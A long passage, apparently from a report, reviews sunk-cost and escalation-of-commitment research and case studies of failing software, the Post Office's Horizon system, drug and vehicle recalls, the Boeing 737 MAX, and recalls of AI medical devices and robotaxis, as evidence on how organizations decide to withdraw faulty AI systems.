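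Handing the decision to someone new would address only self-justification, because the newcomer may still be swayed by the same loss or nearly finished repair.

### How large the effect is

A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes, covering research from 1976 to 2013, found that sunk costs shift decisions by about half a standard deviation on average, though results varied widely between studies. If answers follow a bell curve, a person with a high sunk cost will lean further towards continuing than a person with a low one about 64% of the time. An effect of this size could decide a close case, but it would seldom outweigh strong evidence of a fault.

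The meta-analysis separated two kinds of decision that earlier researchers had mixed together. In a utilization decision, people choose whether to use something they have already paid for, as with the theatre tickets. In a progress decision, they choose whether to put more money into something unfinished, as with the aircraft. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations for utilization and 0.44 for progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

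Time had opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. The longer ago people had paid for something, the less the payment influenced whether they used it, perhaps because the memory of paying fades. For progress decisions, the sunk-cost effect was stronger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the next, possibly because a long project also takes years of work, which people count as a further investment.

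A deployed AI system mostly resembles the theatre tickets. The organization has paid to install it, it partly works, and staff decide every day whether to use it. If the results carry over, past spending should influence those decisions most strongly soon after launch, when users may also be discovering the first faults. The effect should then weaken over time.

Once an organization pays for a repair, an extra monitoring tool or a new round of training, it faces a progress decision, because each payment is a new investment in an unfinished task. The evidence suggests that sunk-cost bias may grow as the repairs drag on. The organization therefore has more reason to doubt its own judgement in a second year of repairs than in a second year of untroubled use. Per-request fees are not sunk costs, because they end when use ends.

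Sunk cost is only one influence on escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis of escalation research by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, sorted the causes into features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, social pressure and the structure of the organization. The average effect of sunk costs alone therefore does not measure the combined influences on a manager who chose the AI system, has promised results to a board and works in a department built around it.

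The averages also come mostly from studies of students responding to imaginary scenarios. Only three samples in the studies of progress decisions consisted of non-students with a strong background in economic decisions. Students tended to show slightly larger effects in progress decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Older adults showed smaller effects in utilization decisions. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference in either kind of decision.

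### A failed replication of Staw

Staw's result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the investment task in Polish, using Staw's text. They recruited 425 people and excluded those who finished implausibly fast or slowly, leaving 365, about one and a half times the original sample. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well. Whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference, and those responsible for a failing choice did not give it extra money.

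Białek and colleagues considered whether participants had answered without much thought because no real money was at stake. Bored participants might split the $20 million evenly, but only 11% did so, and excluding them barely changed the results. Skill with numbers and a tendency to check intuitive answers did not predict how participants allocated the money.

The replication differed from the original in ways that could matter. Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw had, because this could affect memory as well as commitment. But writing a justification may be part of what makes people feel responsible. The participants were also mostly aged 18 to 26 and came from social media, personal contacts and a paid online panel, whereas Staw used business students.

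Białek and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups. Staw's central claim is about the combined effect of responsibility and failure, which is harder to detect because it depends on groups of about 90 people each. An effect as large as Staw's should probably still have shown up.

The replication undermines the claim that being responsible for a failing choice reliably makes people invest more in it. It did not test the sunk cost effect, because the company had spent the same $10 million in every condition. It also did not test how managers behave when their reputations are at stake, because participants answered an online survey that had no consequences for their careers.

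Other replication attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry on Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. It omits earlier work. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which people are responsible for a bad result. Their 96 participants gave the failing division 46% of the money, compared with about 65% in Staw's experiment. Białek and colleagues mention a 1994 study that found escalation in simulated management decisions, a 1993 study that did not find it in marketing, and a 2017 study that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

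There is stronger evidence that people are swayed by past spending than by being responsible for it, so anyone designing rules for withdrawing AI systems should not assume that the person who bought a system is the main obstacle to withdrawing it.

### Basketball teams and their draft picks

Professional basketball offers a test with real money and professional decision-makers. Teams in the NBA, the US league, take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and an early pick costs more than a late one. Once the player has joined, the pick is a sunk cost, so the coach should give playing time to whoever plays best.

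Staw and Hoang (1995) used draft order to measure what NBA players had cost their teams. They found that early picks got more time on court, were less likely to be traded and lasted longer in the league, even after adjusting for performance, injuries and position.

A coach may be right to be patient with a player who was picked early, as McAfee and colleagues' general argument about past spending would predict. Scouts may have seen promise in the player that the statistics had not yet captured. Camerer and Weber (1999) tested this and other rational explanations using the records of later players. They still found escalation, but the effect was smaller and statistically weaker than the one Staw and Hoang had reported.

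Later researchers looked for players who cost different amounts but were about equally promising. The last player chosen in the first round of the draft should be about as good as the first player chosen in the second, but teams treat first-round picks as more valuable and pay them more. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015) compared NBA players on either side of such cut-offs and found that the higher-ranked picks did not get more playing time. Keefer (2017) made a similar comparison in American football but found that the better-paid players started more games.

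The effect in sport is therefore uncertain and probably smaller than the first study suggested. But sunk costs should be easier to ignore in sport than in many other settings, because teams have detailed statistics on every player and substitutes on the bench, and a poor choice can lose them the game. An organization with an AI system often has only vague measures of the system's performance and no substitute ready. Vague measures leave more room for bias, though lacking a substitute is a sound reason to hesitate before withdrawing the system.

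### When a language model decides

A manager may ask an AI model whether to keep a faulty system, hoping that the model has no past decisions to defend. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* reports 6,500 trials that tested whether o4-mini, an OpenAI language model from April 2025, escalates commitment.

In the first 2,000 trials, the model performed Staw's task. When a division's results were bad, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if the model had chosen the division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Responsibility for the choice thus slightly reduced the funding after a failure, the reverse of Staw's finding. After good results, the model gave the division about $14 million in either case. However, Staw's experiment is famous and the prompts kept its dates and division names, so the model may have recognized the task as one with a known right answer.

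In another 2,000 trials, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment alone. The model never agreed in the 500 trials where that investment had gone badly and the executive wanted to put more money into the same division. The rest of the experiment is hard to interpret. The paper reports support in 12.6% of the trials where the executive proposed moving money out of the failing division, but it describes this measure as support for the executive's plan in one place and as support for escalation in another.

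The third experiment had two copies of the model discuss a failing investment for three rounds. Copies that decided together as equals escalated in 249 of 251 trials, compared with 115 of 249 when one copy decided and the other only advised. If correct, this would be a serious warning against asking several copies of a model to check one another. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists the average share going to Consumer Products as 46% in one group and 99% in the other, which would combine to 73%, but it gives the overall average as 49%. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

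In the last 2,000 trials, researchers prompted the model to play a finance executive who had championed one division for more than two decades. The division was declining, and the executive's stock options and reputation depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's university education. The model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of these trials.

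The paper compares this with an even split of the money, which is a poor baseline, and has no control condition in which a neutral executive sees the same two divisions. The executive also has selfish reasons to support the division, because its collapse would reduce the value of the executive's stock options. A person in that position might fund it without any sunk-cost bias, like the manager who keeps a faulty system on to protect future pay, so the model may have been playing the role accurately.

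The results still suggest that a manager who asks an AI model whether to withdraw a system could take the easy precaution of asking in two ways. A prompt written by the system's champion, with a long account of what the team has invested and what its members stand to lose, may get different advice from one that gives only the fault, the expected harm and the cost of stopping. The experiment tested only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken, and its questions were about company divisions. None was about switching off an AI system, let alone one built on the same model as the adviser.

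### From questionnaires to organizations

Most of this evidence comes from people spending imaginary money, and behaviour can change when the stakes are real. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants showed the usual sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect in a task where they had to act. Friedman and colleagues (2007) built a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most ignored the cost of the voyage. In a large field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold households a water purifier at different prices and found no consistent evidence that those who paid more used it more.

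The effect sometimes appears outside questionnaires. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work for a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. Most participants took the better ticket, however, and a committee with a clearly better alternative might do the same.

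Organizations also differ from the individuals in these experiments. A decision to withdraw an AI system may pass through a technical team, a legal department and a board, made up mostly of people who did not choose the system. Their distance from the original choice should weaken self-justification, but it may not remove the influence of past spending. Białek and colleagues describe research by Olivola (2018) in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A new manager could feel a similar obligation to a predecessor's project.

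Participants in sunk-cost experiments usually make one or two decisions, minutes apart, with all the facts on a single page, whereas an organization learns about a fault gradually and can put off deciding after every report. Deciding repeatedly might give the organization more chances to correct a mistake, or each small repair might become a reason to make another. Researchers cannot tell which happens from a single answer to a questionnaire.

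Researchers also tend to write problems in which stopping is clearly right, so anyone who continues has made an error. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points out that people also abandon successful courses of action too early. The aircraft problem could not reveal that mistake, because the rival's plane was better in every respect.

The main limitation of these experiments is that participants lose almost nothing by stopping. A student who abandons the aircraft does not have to find work for its engineers or fly passengers without it. The experiments can therefore show that past spending influences some people even when they are free to stop, but not how much of a real organization's delay in withdrawing a system comes from that influence rather than from dependence on the system.

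## Case studies of failing software projects and retired software

Software projects involve real organizations spending real money, unlike most sunk-cost experiments. They also help to separate bias from dependence. Nobody relies on an unfinished system, so stopping the project interrupts no daily work. An organization that continues a hopeless project must have a reason other than dependence, such as past spending, a manager's reputation or an urgent need to replace old software. Once people use a system every day, dependence becomes a possible reason too.

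### How often projects escalate

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information systems auditors, who monitor software projects but whose careers seldom depend on them. Of the 2,231 American members of ISACA who were sent questionnaires, 579 replied. ISACA is also the association behind the 2026 poll on halting AI systems. The study counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and still received resources after the point when, in the auditor's judgment, the organization should have stopped or redirected it.

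The 361 most experienced auditors said that, on average, 38% of their last five projects and 30% of the projects in their whole careers had escalated. Escalation lasted 21 months on average before the organization stopped or redirected the project, and in one case it lasted 21 years.

These figures are reliable only if the auditors correctly judged which projects deserved to continue. The estimates may also be too high, since companies may send auditors mainly to troubled projects. Keil and colleagues point out that they could instead be too low, because companies that employ such auditors may manage their projects better than most.

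Of the escalated projects, 23% ended as completed successes, compared with 84% of a comparison group. Much of that gap comes from how the survey chose the groups, because it asked auditors in the comparison group to pick a completed project that had gone so smoothly that they never thought of stopping it. The 23% is more interesting than the gap, because it means that nearly a quarter of the projects an auditor had wanted to stop or redirect eventually worked.

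The auditors also described the attitudes of the person who decided to continue. If that person spoke of having come too far or being too close to the end to quit, the odds that the project was a case of escalation were about 21 times as high, after adjusting for its size. If the person cited past investment, the odds were about four times as high. This fits Conlon and Garland's experiments, in which closeness to completion mattered more than money spent.

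The survey cannot cleanly separate the two motives. The statement "We have come too far to quit now" counted as a sign of closeness to completion, but it could equally express regret about past spending. The auditors also knew how each project had gone when they described the decision-maker's motives, and may have read those motives into the failures.

Software teams can easily misjudge how close they are to finishing. Programmers' estimates of their progress tend to rise steadily to 90% and then stall, and some projects stay "90% complete" for half their total duration. A team repairing a faulty AI system could misjudge its progress in the same way, because it does not know how many faults remain.

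### Good money after bad in California

In 1992, California's Department of Social Services hired Lockheed Martin to build a statewide child-support system in three years for $75.5 million. By 1995 the system was unfinished and its estimated cost had reached $260 million, according to *Cutting Your Losses*, an article on how organizations get out of failing projects. Keil and colleagues recount that the state's information-technology department carried on as though nothing were wrong. In April 1997, a committee of the state assembly asked how bad a project had to become before the official in charge would consider ending it. He cancelled the California project that November, after direct spending of $100 million. Estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345 million.

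*Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes another Californian project, in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles set out to modernize its databases for $29 million. Frank Zolin became the department's director more than three years into the project. Junior staff warned him about it in his first month, and the head of the data centre called it "a turkey". A review then raised the cost estimate to $57 million. Zolin, who later explained his reasoning, continued the project.

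He later said the department had already committed $35 million to $40 million, so spending another million on a proposed solution seemed a good bet to save a $45 million investment. "I probably made that bet three or four times," he said. He ended the project after six years, when a new plan put the cost at $185 million. By then the department had spent at least $49.4 million.

Zolin had inherited the project, so he cannot have initially continued it to defend his own first choice. Past spending clearly influenced him, but his decision also resembled Adner's "rational escalation", in which a small final payment is worth making. His mistake was to keep believing that the next payment would be enough. A manager who approves one more repair to an AI system should therefore compare the supplier's earlier estimates with what the repairs actually cost.

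Persistence worked out better at a European bank that Keil and Mähring call EuroBank, which was building a new system for payments and transfers. The project's cost estimate rose from 8 million to 25 million. Keil and Mähring divide the escalation into three phases. First, the project drifted because people disagreed about what they were building. Then managers treated each problem as an isolated incident, for example by replacing the project manager without settling the disagreement. Finally, the project's supporters explained away its past troubles and argued that every alternative was worse.

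A bank's new chief executive halted regular work for a month, reassessed the project and cut every nonessential function. The bank completed the system and was still using it when Keil and Mähring wrote about it. A rule that cancelled any project that reached twice its budget would have ended this one.

### How bad news gets lost

Researchers call it the "mum effect" when staff keep bad news from their superiors, and the "deaf effect" when superiors ignore or heavily discount bad news they are given. Keil and colleagues count both as escalation, because in either case the project continues even though someone in the organization knows the bad news.

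Staff may keep quiet about a failing project to protect their reputations, like the insurer's manager who leaves a faulty system on. An executive often cannot tell whether the project's manager was careless or unlucky, so the manager risks blame by reporting even bad luck.

Harrison and Harrell tested this reasoning in a 1993 laboratory experiment, which Keil and colleagues describe. Participants were more likely to continue a doubtful project if they believed that they alone knew its prospects and that stopping would damage their reputation and career. This supports the motive for hiding bad news, but the experiment did not directly measure concealment. In the survey of auditors, which comes closer to measuring it, the odds that a project had escalated were about seven times as high when auditors said that the decision-maker had concealed, distorted or put a positive spin on negative information.

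In 2004, the FBI removed an employee who had tried to draw attention to problems with its project to replace paper case files with software. That March, its director, Robert Mueller, told a congressional subcommittee that the bureau had corrected the problems and that he expected the last part of the system by summer. In January 2005, a consultant's report found the software so incomplete and badly designed that it would be essentially unusable. The FBI cancelled the project after spending $170 million.

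Zolin, by contrast, followed up on the warnings he received. He asked the people managing the database project, who had the most to lose from a bad report, and they told him that it was on schedule and going very well.

Keil and Mähring say that in most, if not all, of the projects they studied, somebody realized early that the project was in trouble. Some of those people may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. Keil and Mähring also observe that employees are especially likely to keep quiet after seeing colleagues ignored or punished for raising a problem. One manager's refusal to listen can therefore deprive later managers of warnings they would have heeded. An organization that uses an AI system also depends on its supplier for some warnings, and the supplier's staff may fear for the contract as well as their careers.

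### Deciding to retire a system in use

In research published in 2011, Brent Furneaux and Michael Wade found that an organization's intention to replace software it already uses depends on shortcomings in what the system can do, weak support for it, and how loosely it is connected to other systems. A misbehaving AI system may meet only the first of these conditions. If its supplier still supports it well and engineers have connected it to many other systems, the other two conditions favour keeping it.

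In a later survey of 112 senior information systems managers, Furneaux and Wade found that those who saw more risk in replacing a system were less inclined to replace it. Managers tended to see more risk in replacing systems that were more complex or had received more investment.

This finding fits both explanations for keeping a faulty system. Past investment may have paid for custom features and connections that would be expensive to rebuild, which is a real switching cost. Past investment may also lead managers to exaggerate the danger of replacing the system. A survey of managers' perceptions cannot distinguish between these explanations. Also, a manager who intends to replace a system may never do it.

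Retiring software can take a long time. In *Intensifying to Cease*, Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019) followed the process at four software companies and found that a company often has to strengthen some of the things that sustain an old system before it can end the others. Otherwise the system may stop too early.

Suppose an insurer is moving its customers from an old claims system to a new one over a year. It may have to pay the old system's engineers more so that they stay until the last customer has moved. This extra spending is part of a plan to retire the system and has an end date, but from outside it looks like escalation because the insurer is spending more on a system it considers a failure. A regulator who sees a company spending heavily on a faulty AI system could ask for its retirement plan and end date. If a serious fault leaves no time for a gradual exit, the company needs a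 fallback that is already working.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

A firm can also retire a system without realizing how much it depends on that system. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes one such firm, a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps the accounts of other companies. The researchers came across it by chance while interviewing accountants about automation.

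Part of that work is tracking fixed assets such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years. The amount a company deducts in its own accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax, and accountants must record the difference each year or the books gradually stop matching. The firm used specialized software that calculated both amounts and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form.

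The software was very reliable, and the accountants stopped checking it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account of the same firm, describes how the accountants submitted the software's reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had questions, one accountant copied and pasted the answers that the software suggested. Another stopped paying attention in training on new tax rules, because the supplier would build the changes into the software anyway. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this function.

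As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for following the rules and teaching the others, but it only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never tested what they knew. Two of them had joined around the time the software arrived, so they had never fully learned to do the work by hand.

In 2015, managers removed the software because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants had asked for features in advance, but they could not ask for functions they did not know the old software performed. One such function was recording the yearly differences between the two sets of deductions, which nobody did for two years, according to the 2018 report.

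Clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. The accountant responsible for the rules had left soon after the decision, and the firm had to hire the old software's supplier to reconstruct the figures. The accountants then taught themselves the work again by opening old client records in an offline version of the software, copying its forms into spreadsheets to work out its logic, and writing manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By the middle of 2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

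This firm did not escalate its commitment to the software. Its managers withdrew it easily because they did not know how much their staff depended on it. In terms of the threshold rule, they greatly underestimated the switching cost, S. Managers could make the same mistake with an AI system if they ask staff whether they could do the work unaided but never have them try.

The skills disappeared partly because the software worked so well. If it had made an obvious mistake every few weeks, the accountants would have had a reason to keep checking. An organization may therefore be least prepared to withdraw an AI system that develops its first serious fault after years of good service.

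The firm was also lucky that it could choose when to remove the software, that the supplier was willing to help, and that the old version still opened. A hospital that withdraws a language model because of a fault may have to do so without notice and while in dispute with the supplier. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the hospital cannot study the old version without the developer's cooperation. The hospital also could not easily copy a language model's logic into a spreadsheet.

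The evidence comes from one firm and mostly from people's memories. In the 2018 report, only three of the interviewees had used both systems, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the software arrived. The two reports also differ on how long the firm had used the software: more than ten years in the first and seven in the second. The errors in the clients' books are firmer evidence than the interviews, although both the lost skill and the new system's missing function contributed to them.

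### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office kept Horizon, its branch accounting system, for decades despite faults that did great harm. It began installing the system in 1999, with ICL, a computer company that Fujitsu controlled and later absorbed, as the supplier. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

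In December 2019, a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. Fujitsu had known of bugs while the Post Office insisted the system was reliable. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the convictions.

The Post Office hired IBM to build a successor to Horizon but abandoned that project in 2016. It later began to build its own replacement, which fell years behind schedule and went far over budget. Meanwhile, it repeatedly extended its contract with Fujitsu, and its branches were still using Horizon in 2025.

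The Post Office kept extending the contract largely because it had no other system that could take payments and keep accounts for its thousands of branches. Sunk costs explain the extensions poorly, because each one bought another period of service that the branches needed. The lack of a replacement may itself have resulted from the Post Office's denial that the system had serious faults, since an organization that denies such faults has little reason to pay for an alternative in good time.

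The Post Office could have kept Horizon running at the counter and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft, so the lack of a replacement does not explain the prosecutions. A hospital can similarly keep a triage system's summaries and ignore its urgency scores. But dropping the figures as evidence would have cast doubt on earlier convictions and exposed the Post Office to compensation claims. Each new conviction increased what it stood to lose by admitting the faults. This resembles escalation of commitment, but the growing record of accusations that the Post Office would have to defend or withdraw mattered far more than the money it had spent on software.

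An organization that uses an AI system to accuse people of fraud or reject their claims could get into the same position. It may be unable to replace the system quickly, but it can usually require independent evidence before acting on the system's outputs.

### Systems that nobody writes about

Case studies cannot establish how often organizations retire software without trouble, because researchers and journalists seldom write about uneventful shutdowns. Even collections of government algorithms that courts or ministers ended tend to start with systems that attracted attention.

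Some failures are also missing. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that many companies would be reluctant to let researchers study their lost skills, because the findings could harm their reputation. The known cases may make retirement look harder than it usually is, or they may leave out many firms that struggled in private.

In the survey by Keil and colleagues, 20 of 243 escalated projects ended with the organization withdrawing the system after putting it into use, but the survey does not separate easy withdrawals from difficult ones. Records for AI are even thinner because, as Frimpong observes, sector regulators do not track when AI systems are retired. To estimate how often withdrawal causes serious trouble, somebody would have to list every system that a group of organizations retired over several years and check what happened to the work afterwards. Without that information, a manager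 cannot know whether the accounting firm's two years of missing entries are typical or rare.

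## Records of product recalls and drug withdrawals

Regulators of medicines, vehicles and medical devices publish most withdrawals and recalls with dates, so researchers can measure how long a product stayed in use after someone first reported harm. The records are less useful for explaining why it stayed in use. A "recall" can also mean a repair, as with cars, which owners usually keep after the manufacturer fixes them.

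### How long harmful medicines stay on sale

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, tried to find every prescription medicine withdrawn anywhere since 1950 because of a suspected adverse reaction. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals, and found 644 withdrawn products. They removed herbal and over-the-counter products, medicines that companies dropped for purely commercial reasons, and a few others, which left 462. For each one they looked up the launch year, the earliest published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

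The median time from first report to first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the medicines took between one and 15 years. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years.

Some of that time is reasonable caution, since a first report may be one doctor's letter about one patient. But regulators and companies often acted on weak evidence. For 71% of the medicines, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports or something similar. Only six withdrawals followed a systematic review of studies.

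Over the decades, doctors and researchers have become faster at first reporting harm after a medicine's launch, but among medicines launched after 1960, the time from that report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened. Medicines with a quick first report also did not tend to be withdrawn quickly after it. An organization that buys better monitoring for an AI system should therefore not assume that it will also decide sooner to withdraw it.

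The way the list was compiled makes recent decisions look faster than they are. A medicine launched in 2005 could appear in it only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, while one launched in 1965 could have been withdrawn at any time over half a century. The list also leaves out medicines that regulators kept on sale with a new warning, which may have been the right decision. Withdrawal is rare, and Onakpoya and colleagues cite a figure of less than 2% of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1950 and 2011.

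Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew 63 and European countries 309, a gap that Onakpoya and colleagues attribute partly to weaker monitoring and regulation in Africa. They had no data on where each medicine had been approved, so some of the 179 may have been on sale in only one country. Others probably stayed on sale elsewhere after one country had judged them too dangerous.

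### How many recalled cars get repaired

A manufacturer can announce a recall promptly and still leave many faulty products in use. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tracks completion rates, the share of recalled vehicles that manufacturers have repaired. Repairs are free, but its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) reports an average rate of 73.4% for recalls issued in 2024 and 61.5% for those issued in 2021. These were the highest and lowest averages for any year since 2014.

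To have a recalled car repaired, owners have to hear about the recall, make an appointment and do without the car for a while. NHTSA found that the share of recalled vehicles repaired depends on the age of the vehicle, the manufacturer, the faulty component and how long the remedy takes to arrive. Completion rates are lower for tyres, child seats and other equipment than for vehicles, mainly because manufacturers can look up vehicle owners in state registration records.

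Manufacturers sometimes recall vehicles before a remedy is ready. Between 2021 and 2025, they had a final remedy within two months in 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. In 41 recalls, covering about 6 million vehicles, the remedy took more than a year. NHTSA tells owners to stop driving only when the danger is severe, so most people waiting for a part keep driving a car they know is faulty. They usually do so because they need to get to work, not because they are escalating a commitment.

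### What makes managers recall

Firms start nearly all recalls of medical products in the US without an order from the FDA, as the operations researcher George Ball explains in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*. Managers therefore have a lot of discretion. *The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) reports an experiment on how 167 managers at a large medical-device company use it, and a repeat of the experiment with 614 people recruited online.

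Managers were less likely to recall a device when a physician could detect the defect before using it, and more likely when they understood the root cause. Ball and colleagues examined the reasoning behind these choices in a further study with 372 people. Whether the defect was detectable changed the harm and cost that participants expected, and expected harm influenced their decisions more. Understanding the root cause affected decisions partly by changing the expected cost, presumably because someone who knows the cause also knows which units to recall and what to repair.

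Neither tendency is necessarily a bias, because a defect that physicians reliably catch does less harm. Assuming that they catch it when they don't would be a mistake, and companies that sell AI systems could easily make it. A supplier may leave a faulty triage product running because a nurse reads every output, even though people can stop checking software that is nearly always right, as the Finnish accountants did.

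The root-cause result is also discouraging for AI, because developers often cannot say why a language model invents a blood pressure reading, while an engineer can often find the cracked part in a pump. Managers who wait for an explanation before they act may wait a long time.

Managers' financial interests may also affect how soon a company starts a recall. Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee, who studied medical-device recalls with Ball and others, told the Illinois News Bureau that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares owned by the chief executive was associated with a 26-day delay in starting a recall. This contrasts with the insurer example, in which giving managers a larger share of the company's gains and losses made them quicker to withdraw a faulty system. A chief executive with many shares loses more when a recall lowers the share price, and may delay the recall for that reason. However,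 slower decisions were associated with a larger fall in the share price, particularly when the defect was severe.

Firms with more female directors also decided faster on life-threatening defects, according to research by Ball described by the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University. Both findings are correlations, and companies whose chief executives own many shares or whose boards include more women may differ in other ways that affect how fast they investigate a complaint.

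### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated what Boeing and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did before and between the crashes, and published its findings in September 2020.

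In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA knew that one bad sensor could make the 737 MAX dive. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, the software that would push the nose down, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing could have advised airlines to stop flying the MAX, and the FAA could have grounded it in the US. Airlines would then have lost flights, and Boeing would have lost deliveries. Instead, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure if the nose kept dropping, and Boeing began to rewrite the software.

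In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Nobody now doubted that the fault was real, so in the threshold rule p was close to 1 and the disagreement was about H, the harm from flying on until the fix arrived. The estimate covered several decades and thousands of aircraft that Boeing had not yet built, so the risk over a few months may have seemed small. The FAA kept the aircraft flying. Airlines could have parked their own planes, but they did not know about the estimate.

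After the second crash, China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX within a day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it on 13 March. By then, 387 were in service. The MAX stayed out of service in the US for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion.

Past spending explains little of this delay. Boeing and the FAA expected a repair soon and relied on pilots to catch the fault in the meantime, much as the managers in Ball's experiment relied on physicians. The committee also blamed commercial pressure at Boeing and an FAA that had delegated too much of its oversight to the company. Grounding the MAX in November would have been expensive, but airlines didn't need it the way post office branches needed Horizon, because they could have cancelled flights or leased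 other aircraft.

The two crashes also show that a regulator's starting assumption affects how soon it acts. The FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause before it would ground the aircraft, while China grounded it first and waited for evidence that it was safe.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database as of November 2024. Companies had recalled 60, or 6.3%. An earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after approval.

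The 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, though this overstates the number of separate faults because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a device and a recall number. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. About 43% of all the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of that difference may be because many AI devices are new and have had little time to be recalled late.

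By the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years. "Unresolved" means that the FDA had not closed the recall, so some hospitals may already have installed a correction. Even so, the figures suggest that software faults often take a long time to deal with.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the clearance year and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also simply have more customers to discover faults.

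The count excludes software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, so it omits algorithm faults that companies corrected quietly.

### Cruise and Waymo

The best-documented recalls of AI systems in daily use are of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for allegedly withholding video of the dragging. Two days after that, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

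Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and updated the software within weeks, but its driverless taxi service never recovered. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, despite having already spent more than $10 billion. By then a regulator had stopped the service, and hardly anyone depended on it because passengers could take another taxi.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has recalled its software several times since. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's dated account of one fault. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars running that release stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had inferred that they were blocking the bus.

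| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known event |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The fix reached every car 56 days after the first event, far faster than most drug withdrawals. Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, so the cars kept passing school buses while engineers worked. The fault had appeared only with the new release, so a rollback was an obvious option, but Waymo does not mention one in its account. Perhaps the older release had faults of its own.

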